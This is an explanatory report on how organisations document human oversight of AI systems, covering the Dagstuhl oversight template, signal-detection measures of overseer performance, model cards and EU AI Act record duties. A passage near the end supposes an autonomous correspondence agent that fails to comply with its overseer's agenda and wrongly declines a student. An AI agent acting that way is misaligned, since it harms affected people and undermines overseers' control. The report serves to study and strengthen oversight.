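# Documenting oversight architectures for AI systems: templates and their use in healthcare, finance and other high-risk sectors

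## What it means to document oversight of an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. An organisation's oversight architecture consists of the people, tools, procedures and powers it uses to do this. Documenting the architecture means describing it in enough detail that someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, an auditor or a person affected by the system, can check it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and organisations in many other places cite the presence of a human reviewer as proof that they have a system under control.

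For example, a company might ask job applicants to record answers to interview questions and use an AI tool to score each recording for how well the applicant fits the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns three kinds of overseer to such a tool. A hiring manager decides whether each applicant's score is fit to use. A technician monitors the tool's performance figures across many applicants. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfair treatment.

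A record of this arrangement has to state who the overseers are, what each of them monitors, how often they check, what they have the power to do, and whom they answer to. The last two are the easiest to leave out. In the example, the description "a human reviews every score" would not tell an outsider that the manager can ignore a score but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring tool. It also omits that the manager answers to a group leader for filling posts quickly, which is a reason to accept scores without much thought.

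### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. They may use technology to help them, and the work may be divided among several people or organisations. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

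The definition requires oversight to be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer, because nobody gave that colleague the job. Training, interface design and decent working hours also fall outside the definition. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes them as conditions that enable oversight rather than as oversight itself.

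Definitions of oversight differ, and the choice of definition determines what goes into the record. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, focuses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) on the moment when a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. A record based on this approach would cover the hiring manager and might omit the technician. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) likewise excludes engineering decisions from oversight, even when the person overseeing the system makes them. Gaube and colleagues, however, count retraining a faulty model as oversight. Their wider definition suits documentation better, since many failures become visible only across hundreds of cases.

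### Two layers and three kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the job to be done, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has four corresponding parts: the task of reducing risk, supporting technology, overseers, and an organisation with its rules and reporting lines. In the hiring example, the scoring tool belongs to the task layer, while a tool that warns of poor audio belongs to the oversight layer. The Dagstuhl group's published template for documenting oversight arrangements follows this division.

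The hiring manager appears in both layers, using the scores to pick candidates and also checking whether the scores are sound. This is legitimate because the layers consist of roles and one person may hold several, but those roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper. A record that lists people by name without their roles would not show this conflict.

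Within the oversight layer Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** checks single outputs and corrects them before they cause harm, as when the manager sets aside one applicant's score.
- **Systemic oversight** follows performance over many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. The technician may notice that scores for one group of applicants are drifting downwards.
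- **Compliance oversight** checks the system and its use against law, contract and standards, and enforces them.

The first two kinds of oversight differ mainly in timescale. Compliance oversight differs from both in the standard it applies. A tool can perform exactly as its engineers intended and still break discrimination law.

### The oversight cycle

Overseers carry out a process within a static architecture. Gaube and colleagues model this process as a control loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose the warning tool reports that the transcript of one interview contains many errors. The manager notices the warning (monitor), judges that the score probably understates the applicant's ability (assess), chooses to disregard the score (decide) and evaluates the recording unaided (intervene). The intervention changes the situation, which the manager continues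 to monitor. An overseer can also decide to do nothing, and a record that logs only interventions will omit that decision.

Oversight loops that run at different speeds are connected. For example, a manager who cannot repair the transcription software can report a fault to the technician, whose loop may take weeks and end with the tool switched off. An organisation can document its oversight architecture once and revise it when staff or tools change. The oversight process also needs an audit trail, which is a time-stamped log of outputs and human actions that lets someone reconstruct a decision later.

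To monitor an AI system well, overseers need relevant information and the ability to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill and willingness, as well as an intervention that is feasible at that moment and has acceptable consequences. Switching off the hiring tool causes some delay, but Gaube and colleagues note that the air traffic controllers in their example cannot stop aircraft in flight while they decide what to do.

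### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues address the same problem by focusing on the person who oversees the system. They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Advisers in Polish job centres had something close to a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had formal authority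 to change the category. However, the EDPS recounts that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even if the overseer is conscientious.

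*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many let them through without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

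Some of these conditions are easier to document than others. An organisation can list who holds which permissions, and an auditor can test whether the stop button works. Intentions can't be recorded or tested this way, but the targets and incentives that shape them can be recorded, and a serious record would include them. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* instead measures whether harm actually fell, which the four conditions don't guarantee, because an overseer could meet all of them and still miss the errors that matter.

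There is little evidence for the framework so far. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Sterz and colleagues do not empirically validate a universal test. It also cites a 2022 review in which Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. That finding is a good reason to distrust a record that only assigns a duty.

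### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a psychological theory of tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, to people who must spot wrong AI outputs among many sound ones. The theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which a count of overrides does not distinguish. Sensitivity is how well a person tells errors from sound outputs. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given some evidence of one.

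Take three invented overseers who each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (hits) | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Sound outputs overridden (false alarms) | 60 | 95 | 8 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 890 | 855 | 942 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% | 50% |
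| False-alarm rate | 6.3% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A value of zero means the person does no better than chance. Overseers A and B have the same override rate, but B performs at about chance. Overseer C tells good outputs from bad as well as A does, but wants stronger evidence before overriding and so lets half the errors through.

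B needs better information or training. C may need a different rule, because Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may refrain from overriding when they lack a good explanation. A duty to document oversight can therefore weaken it. Whether A or C is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a missed cancer does more harm than a legitimate bank payment delayed for an hour.

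An ordinary log shows how often overseers override an AI system, but not which of its outputs were wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is equally compatible with alert officers using an accurate system and with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A high correction rate is also inconclusive, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns, and needs to be read alongside a qualitative review of cases. To measure more than the override rate, an auditor must know the right answers, either from later outcomes or from a seeded-error test, which gives overseers outputs with known errors and counts how many they catch.

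Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that scoring the detection of unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. A record that reports a detection rate for unfair outputs should therefore state the standard used.

### Model cards and datasheets

Documents about AI systems were common before anyone proposed templates for oversight. The best known is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card includes an address for questions, but no field for who monitors the model in use or who may switch it off.

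Datasheets document datasets in a similar way. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the datasheets for electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, what it is for, and how it is distributed and maintained.

The gap exists because the developer writes documents such as model cards, usually before anyone has used the model. The same model may later be used in a hospital and in an insurance office, and the developer does not know who will oversee it in each place or what powers they will have. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The deployer has most of the information that an outsider wants about oversight.

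Wider use of model cards has not closed the gap. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. They argue that cards still cannot divide responsibility between the original developer and those who build on the model. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) argue that model cards and datasheets do not fully capture how oversight, escalation and accountability fit into daily work.

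*TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, has a section on human oversight with space to record options for overriding the system in an emergency. In *Map*, part of its playbook on AI risk, the US standards agency NIST advises organisations to document requirements, roles and responsibilities for overseeing deployed systems.

### Three questions for an auditor

Even when the record is complete, an auditor may want to establish any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

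Job descriptions, permissions, escalation rules and training plans can establish whether the oversight arrangement exists on paper. The Polish job centres would have passed this test, since their procedures gave advisers the authority to change a category.

To check whether people followed the documented oversight process, an auditor needs records of what reviewers did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends examining how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, how long they spend and how they handle exceptions. Robodebt fails this check because its reviewers did little actual review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently.

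Overseers can follow procedure faithfully without reducing harm. Overseer B in the table could open every file, write a reason for every override and still catch no more errors than would be expected by chance. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the overseers, such as the provider supplying a better model. The evaluation working group at the Dagstuhl seminar therefore included the AI system's performance with and without oversight among its measures, along with an organisation's documentation and how closely interventions follow protocol.

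## The Dagstuhl template, field by field

The Dagstuhl template is a set of blank tables in which an organisation describes an AI system and the people who oversee it. Work on it began at Dagstuhl Seminar 25272, held from 29 June to 4 July 2025. The Dagstuhl news item *Can there be oversight for AI* linked the seminar's timing to the EU AI Act, most of whose rules were then due to apply by August 2026.

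The five organisers, Langer and colleagues, list 29 participants. All worked at universities or research institutes except Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft and Carola Plesch of the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. None came from a hospital, an airline or a bank. Working groups discussed definitions, evaluation, two use cases (hiring and self-driving cars), and human, technical and legal difficulties. In a closing session, the whole seminar combined the results into a general architecture.

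Participants turned the architecture into a form by drawing on earlier accounts of effective oversight, including that of Sterz and colleagues, and identifying the attributes an organisation would need to decide on. They revised the form through case studies, and Gaube and colleagues published it in May 2026. All 20 authors had attended the seminar.

The Dagstuhl template is for developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers, and its suggested uses are workshops, audits and design reviews. It serves design teams, who need prompts that make them think, better than regulators, who need answers they can check.

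The Dagstuhl template has four boxes for the task layer. For each kind of oversight, it adds four boxes for the arrangement and four for the steps of the oversight cycle. A form that covers real-time, systemic and compliance oversight therefore has 28 boxes, with 86 suggested prompts in total.

### The task layer

In the *task* box, users state the goals of the work, its risks and its measurable outcomes. The risks matter most, because the rest of the form describes how people reduce them. If a hospital writes only "diagnostic errors", an auditor can't tell whether its overseers are looking for the right ones, but can check for a specific risk such as "missed bleeding in the brain".

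The *AI system* box covers the system's main parts, what it does, its inputs and outputs, how independently it acts, and its known limitations. A blank under limitations may mean the provider never told the deployer about them, in which case the overseers don't know what to watch for. Vague answers about autonomy are also a warning sign, because "decision support" could describe a tool that offers a second opinion or one that decides which patient's scan a doctor opens first.

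The *humans* box is for the people who use the system and the people it affects. Its prompts cover competence, discretion, responsibilities and intentions. These suit a radiologist or a hiring manager but make little sense for a job applicant, who has no duties towards the scoring tool. That makes it easy to leave affected people out. Of the four example forms that Gaube and colleagues completed, only the insulin delivery form describes affected people in this box, and in that case the patient also operates the device.

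The *organisation* box covers reporting lines, rules, procedures and resources. A thorough answer can show that an overseer reports to someone whose main concern is speed. But no prompt mentions targets or bonuses, so an organisation could answer every prompt and still omit the kind of incentive that undermined review in Robodebt. The gap is surprising because Gaube and colleagues themselves warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

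### The oversight layer

Users fill in the next four boxes separately for each kind of oversight.

The *oversight task* box has prompts for purpose, goals, outcomes and the risks of the oversight itself, such as unclear escalation. The risks prompt is one of the best on the form because it makes an organisation consider how its safeguard could fail. The outcomes prompt is also useful, because an overseer can be shown to have missed a target for reducing errors but not a goal like "ensure safety". An empty outcomes line suggests that nobody has decided what would count as failure.

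*Oversight technology* means dashboards, warning systems and audit logs. Users describe what these tools do, how they connect to the AI system, how they signal a problem and how they can break. The box is optional because people can oversee some systems without special tools, but a blank can also mean that overseers see only the AI system's output. If users list the tools but not how they can break, a reader can't tell whether an alarm is silent because all is well or because it has stopped working. A separate box for each kind of oversight makes sense here, since the human factors group at the seminar suggested that auditors need different tools from people who monitor a system as it runs.

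The *oversight personnel* box covers competence, authority, responsibility and intentions. A form that lists many responsibilities but no authority describes someone who will be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats in this way.

Three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer have a rough counterpart in this box. The fourth, self-control, is missing, since the box has no prompt about shift length, boredom or interruptions. The intentions prompt also has limited value, because organisations will tend to write down what the job is for, which may differ from an overseer's actual motives.

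The last box, *oversight organisation*, covers whether oversight falls to one person or a team, whether several organisations share it, and which rules and committees govern it. It also covers reporting, coordination with other departments, and constraints such as limited staff. A vague answer here can hide the fact that nobody receives the reports. For example, "Staff escalate problems to the relevant team" leaves open which team, how soon it must respond and what counts as a problem. The Dagstuhl form gives "escalation pathways" only as an example of a reporting mechanism, whereas *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes pathways that specify triggers, named parties and response times.

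### The process steps

The remaining boxes follow the cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Users again complete a set for each kind of oversight.

The *monitor* field covers which signals overseers receive, how they interpret those signals and how often they check them. "Continuous" is a common answer for frequency, but often a weak one because no one can watch a screen continuously for a whole shift. A weekly review with a date and an attendance list is easier to verify.

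*Assess risk* consists of a single instruction to define the risk assessment process, with no prompts beneath it, so an entry can leave out how the risk would be assessed. In the completed hiring form, the entry names the main risk, that the tool is unsuitable for certain applicants, but doesn't explain how an overseer would judge whether that risk is present in a given case. An organisation could write much the same entry without having set a threshold for concern.

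In the *decide* box, users say whether overseers follow set rules or their own judgement, and how they record their reasons. If the answer is "own discretion", two overseers may treat the same case differently, and an auditor will have no standard to judge either of them by. If nobody records reasons, an auditor can't tell from the log whether someone considered an output before accepting it or just clicked through.

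The *Intervene* field covers the types of intervention and their timing. At the seminar, both use-case groups also discussed whether the system has a safe state. The group on self-driving cars asked whether such a state exists for a vehicle and whether an overseer can always enforce it. The hiring group asked what the term means for a system that doesn't work in real time. The form includes neither question, so "Stop the system" looks like a complete answer even if nobody has worked out what happens to the cases still waiting.

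### Instructions and flexibility

The instructions have four steps:

1. Choose which kinds of oversight are relevant to the project or role. A system designer might cover the task and real-time oversight, while someone writing organisational policy might cover the task and compliance oversight.
2. Work out which of these the organisation is mainly responsible for, and concentrate on them.
3. Fill in the descriptive boxes for the chosen layers.
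4. Describe the monitoring and intervention cycle for each of them.

Users may skip any layer or prompt that doesn't apply. They may also add, change or remove prompts, which Gaube and colleagues describe as examples, not a checklist.

The example forms differ a good deal as a result. Gaube and colleagues chose not to edit them for consistency, because they wanted to show that the template adapts to different fields.

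| | Hiring | Air traffic control | Insulin delivery | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of oversight covered | All three, in shared boxes | All three, separately | Real-time and systemic | All three, separately |
| Entry for overseers' authority | None | Real-time and compliance only | Both kinds covered | All three |
| Headings beyond the template | None | Four | None | None |

There is a good case for this freedom. A national air traffic service and a patient with an insulin pump have little in common, and if both had to answer the same 86 prompts, many of the answers would be filler. If the purpose is to find design flaws, as stated in the instructions, the people doing the work are best placed to decide where to look.

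This freedom makes the forms harder for outsiders to interpret. The insulin form has no compliance section, although the team wrote in the task section that medical device authorities heavily regulate these products. A reader cannot tell whether the team thought compliance irrelevant, left it to someone else or forgot it. Readers of the hiring form must infer each overseer's authority from the list of interventions. A regulator who received forms like these from 50 employers could not compare them, and an organisation that wanted to hide a problem could leave out the prompts that would reveal it.

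Most of this problem is easy to fix. A short set of compulsory fields, including authority, would make forms comparable on the points that matter most. Users could give a reason for any layer they skip and say who covers it instead. Everything else could stay optional.

### How the authors evaluated it

Gaube and colleagues tried the template in four domains: diagnostic radiology, insulin delivery, air traffic control and hiring. Sub-teams of co-authors with expertise in each domain filled in the forms. They report that in all four cases the template helped them think systematically about the scope and purpose of oversight, clarify who was responsible for what, and identify the institutional and technical support overseers would need. They also found that detailed answers required people with different kinds of expertise, including someone who works directly with the AI system.

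The only specific example comes from hiring. Writing down roles and decision thresholds revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, so their roles needed to be clearer. A template should bring out this sort of flaw. Oddly, the published hiring form doesn't list that risk, so readers can't use it to check the finding.

No independent organisation tested the template, and nobody measured whether oversight improved after people used it. The example forms don't describe any identifiable hospital, employer or control centre, so the sub-teams never had to reconcile their answers with what staff at a real site do. The co-authors had designed the prompts and already knew what each one meant, but a compliance department seeing the form for the first time might read "interpretation" or "coordination" differently.

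The evaluation therefore shows that experts can complete the form and find it helpful, but not that two teams describing the same system would produce similar records. A small, inexpensive study could test this. Other oversight work has similar gaps in its evidence. According to *LAAF*, oversight mechanisms for language-model applications are widely specified, but most independent evaluations of them have used simulated conditions.

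### What the template leaves out

Several things that an auditor would want have no field at all.

The first is **named individuals**. The form lists roles such as "reporting radiologists" or "a technician". This is reasonable, since staff change and a public document shouldn't expose them. But a role can be vacant, and an auditor needs at least a reference to a current staff list to be able to ask someone what they did on a given day.

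**Version and review dates** are also missing. The form doesn't record which version of the AI system it describes, who completed it, when they completed it or when they will review it. The seminar's hiring group concluded that institutions must keep updating the design of oversight as new problems appear. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether anyone has done this, or whether the listed failure modes belong to a model that the provider has since replaced.

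The template covers **caseload** only indirectly, under constraints. The head CT form lists "high workload" there, which is probably true but impossible to check. Numbers are far more informative. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study in which eight university tutors spent three months overseeing an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The students had 2,493 interactions with it, and each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. At that minimum rate, the tutors would review 480 conversations in twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth of the total if each interaction was one conversation. Without these figures, the entry "Tutors review the assistant's conversations" would be accurate but misleading.

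The same study shows why the template also needs a field for **evidence that an intervention works**. The tutors intervened by writing structured feedback on the assistant's answers, but the team used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. On the Dagstuhl form, "written feedback, weekly" would still be an adequate entry in the intervene box. An auditor would learn more from the date of the last intervention or drill, how long it took and what changed afterwards. Gaube and colleagues rightly treat the feasibility of an intervention as a precondition for success in their framework, but the template has no prompt for it.

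Finally, the form has no field for **who prevails when overseers disagree**, although it covers each overseer's authority and how teams coordinate. In the hiring form, both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring tool, but the form includes no rule for who may switch it back on over the other's objection. Overseers can also disagree because they lack a common standard. Faas and colleagues found that their tutors gave contradictory feedback, noticed this and asked for such a standard. The researchers argue that no interface could supply one, because someone has to decide how the assistant ought to behave and take responsibility for that decision. A useful extra field would therefore record what counts as an error and who decided it.

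Like the humans box, this part of the template gives too little coverage to people affected by the system. It has no prompt about how they can contest an outcome. A field for this could draw on *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, which recommends recording how long objections take, how often they succeed and whether a different person re-examines the case. It cautions against judging the process by the number of objections, since people may not know that they can object or may fear the consequences.

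The air traffic control form partly fills these gaps with a section containing four headings that the main template lacks: information flows, feedback loops, evaluation metrics, and dependencies and feasibility. The last heading covers what happens when oversight becomes impossible, and includes backup systems with just enough functionality to land every aircraft. The metrics heading is equally valuable, because the seminar's evaluation group proposed measures ranging from overseers' cognitive load to the time they take to resolve a problem, and the main template includes very few of them. Adding the four headings to the main template would be an obvious first revision.

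### Uses and criticism since publication

No revised template seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor any form completed by an organisation outside the group. The seminar participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable, which would address the template's main weakness if they built it.

Researchers have so far used the paper's ideas more than its template. Faas and colleagues, three of whom helped write the template, borrow the paper's definition of oversight. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites its argument that oversight needs explicitly defined architectures and roles. According to the survey, developers often promise a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. The Dagstuhl template has a place for the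 first two. Users could record accuracy under the outcomes of oversight, but they would have to think of doing so themselves.

AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves, pose a more fundamental challenge. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for highly autonomous systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), written by three of the template's authors and a colleague, develops this point. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings at dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if the leader looked only at monthly totals, she might discover too late that it had been turning away a student who needed supervision.

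Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do much of her work before the agent acts. She writes an agenda that sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its logs with the agenda and revises the agenda. This process can fail if the agenda is incomplete, the system doesn't translate it into a usable form, the agent doesn't comply with it, or nobody properly inspects the logs.

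The Dagstuhl form has room for some of this. The agenda might go under decision protocols and the inspection under systemic monitoring. But the form's cycle begins with monitoring a system that is already running, so it has no step for setting the agenda and no prompt to check that the agent has adopted it. An organisation that uses agents would have to add both.

Baum and colleagues also warn of "oversight theatre", in which people set agendas and keep logs without seriously examining what the agent did. The template carries the same risk, because an organisation can complete all 28 boxes in an afternoon without speaking to any overseers.

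## What the EU AI Act requires to be written down

The Dagstuhl template is voluntary, but the EU AI Act will make some oversight records compulsory for high-risk AI systems, starting no earlier than December 2027. The Act divides these records between the provider and the deployer, and requires much more from the provider.

Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The tool estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan, and loan officers use the score when they decide whom to lend to. Annex III of the Act, a list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring of individuals. Some systems on the list don't count as high-risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people always does. According to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a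 summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so the loan officers' role wouldn't change the tool's classification.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the changes. The Omnibus amended the articles on technical documentation and fundamental rights impact assessments, but not those on logging, instructions for use, oversight design or deployers' duties. It also postponed the dates from which all these duties apply.

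### The provider's file

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before selling the tool and keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The documentation must also give the system's version, its accuracy for the groups it is meant for, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The Dagstuhl template has no field for versions or dates, both of which the law requires.

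The provider makes the assessment, a judgement about design, before any loan officer has used the tool. Annex IV requires the provider to document the metrics used to measure compliance with the Act, which could include measures of oversight. But it doesn't specify any test of whether people catch the tool's mistakes.

The file is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. The provider of a credit-scoring tool checks its own compliance without a notified body, so it is possible that no outsider ever reads the file. The provider must still keep it available for ten years after placing the tool on the market, and an authority can demand it with a reasoned request. If the provider's answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, it risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or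 whichever is lower for smaller companies.

Smaller companies may also use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission has to produce. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies a step above small and medium-sized enterprises. The form will determine how much detail about oversight these companies' files contain.

The bank receives the instructions for use instead. Article 13 requires them to describe the oversight measures, the tool's purpose and accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions are the easiest of these documents for an outsider to obtain, because the provider must submit an electronic copy to the EU's database of high-risk systems. The Act exempts providers of systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control from this requirement.

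Article 14, the article on human oversight itself, governs design and creates no document of its own. The provider can build oversight measures into the tool, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
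- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. The duty on automation bias is the weakest, because a loan officer can know that people tend to trust scores too much and still accept a wrong one at the end of a long day. The article also does not cover workload or targets, which is understandable because it is a rule about design and the provider controls neither.

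### Logs and the two-person rule

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. For most systems, the Act sets no minimum list of fields. A bank could therefore log every score without recording what the loan officer did with it, so an auditor couldn't calculate even an override rate.

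The Act rarely sets a number of overseers, but it does for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The log must identify these people and record the time of use, the database and the input that produced the match. An auditor can use the log to check whether two different people confirmed each match, but not how carefully they did so.

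The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep theirs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Six months would be too short to evaluate oversight of lending, because a borrower may take years to default, and without the logs nobody can compare loan officers' overrides with what happened to the loans. The description of the tool's design would still exist, because the provider must keep it for ten years.

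### The deployer's records

Article 26 has the Act's most direct rule about overseers, which is that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't require the bank to record any of this, whether in a list of overseers, a statement of their powers or a training record, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. A sensible bank will keep such records anyway, because it may have to prove that it complied, but it can decide what they contain.

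The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Under the Act, banks meet the general monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial services law. An outsider who wants to know how a bank monitors its scoring tool may therefore need to look at its banking records rather than documents written for the AI Act.

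The one document in which a deployer must describe its oversight is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Before first using the tool, the bank has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use it
- who is likely to be affected
- the specific risks to those people
- how it will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use
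- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must update the assessment when any of these elements changes. The last item would partly fill the gap in the Dagstuhl template on how people can contest an outcome.

Few private companies have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool. It also does not cover a hospital whose AI system is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Article 27 applies only to the uses listed in Annex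 III.

Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law. Where that document covers the same ground as the AI Act assessment, the Omnibus lets them refer to it or copy parts of it. This avoids duplication, but a reader may need both documents to learn how oversight works. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template for the AI Act assessment, but doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. In the meantime, deployers can use a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as making the assessments meaningful and not merely formal.

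### Who writes what

| Record | Author | Content on oversight | Reader | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Assessment of the measures needed, tools for interpreting output | Authorities on request; notified body, if one is involved | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Oversight measures, accuracy, known risks | Deployer; EU database | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
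| Oversight design (Article 14) | Provider | No separate document | As for the two records above | As above |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system, automatically | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; names of verifiers only for remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer; authorities on request to the provider | At least 6 months, or as financial services law requires |
| Assignment of overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | No document required | None specified | No period set |
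| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | How the deployer implements the oversight measures | Market surveillance authority | No period set |

### What each side can't see

Like the author of a model card, the provider of the credit tool doesn't know who the overseers will be. Article 9, on risk management, requires it to consider the training "to be expected by the deployer" and the "presumable context" of use, so it has to guess at both. Suppose it instructs the bank to have a trained loan officer review every application scored close to the cut-off. The bank has three such officers and 360 such applications a day. Each officer gets 120, which leaves four minutes per application in an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work.

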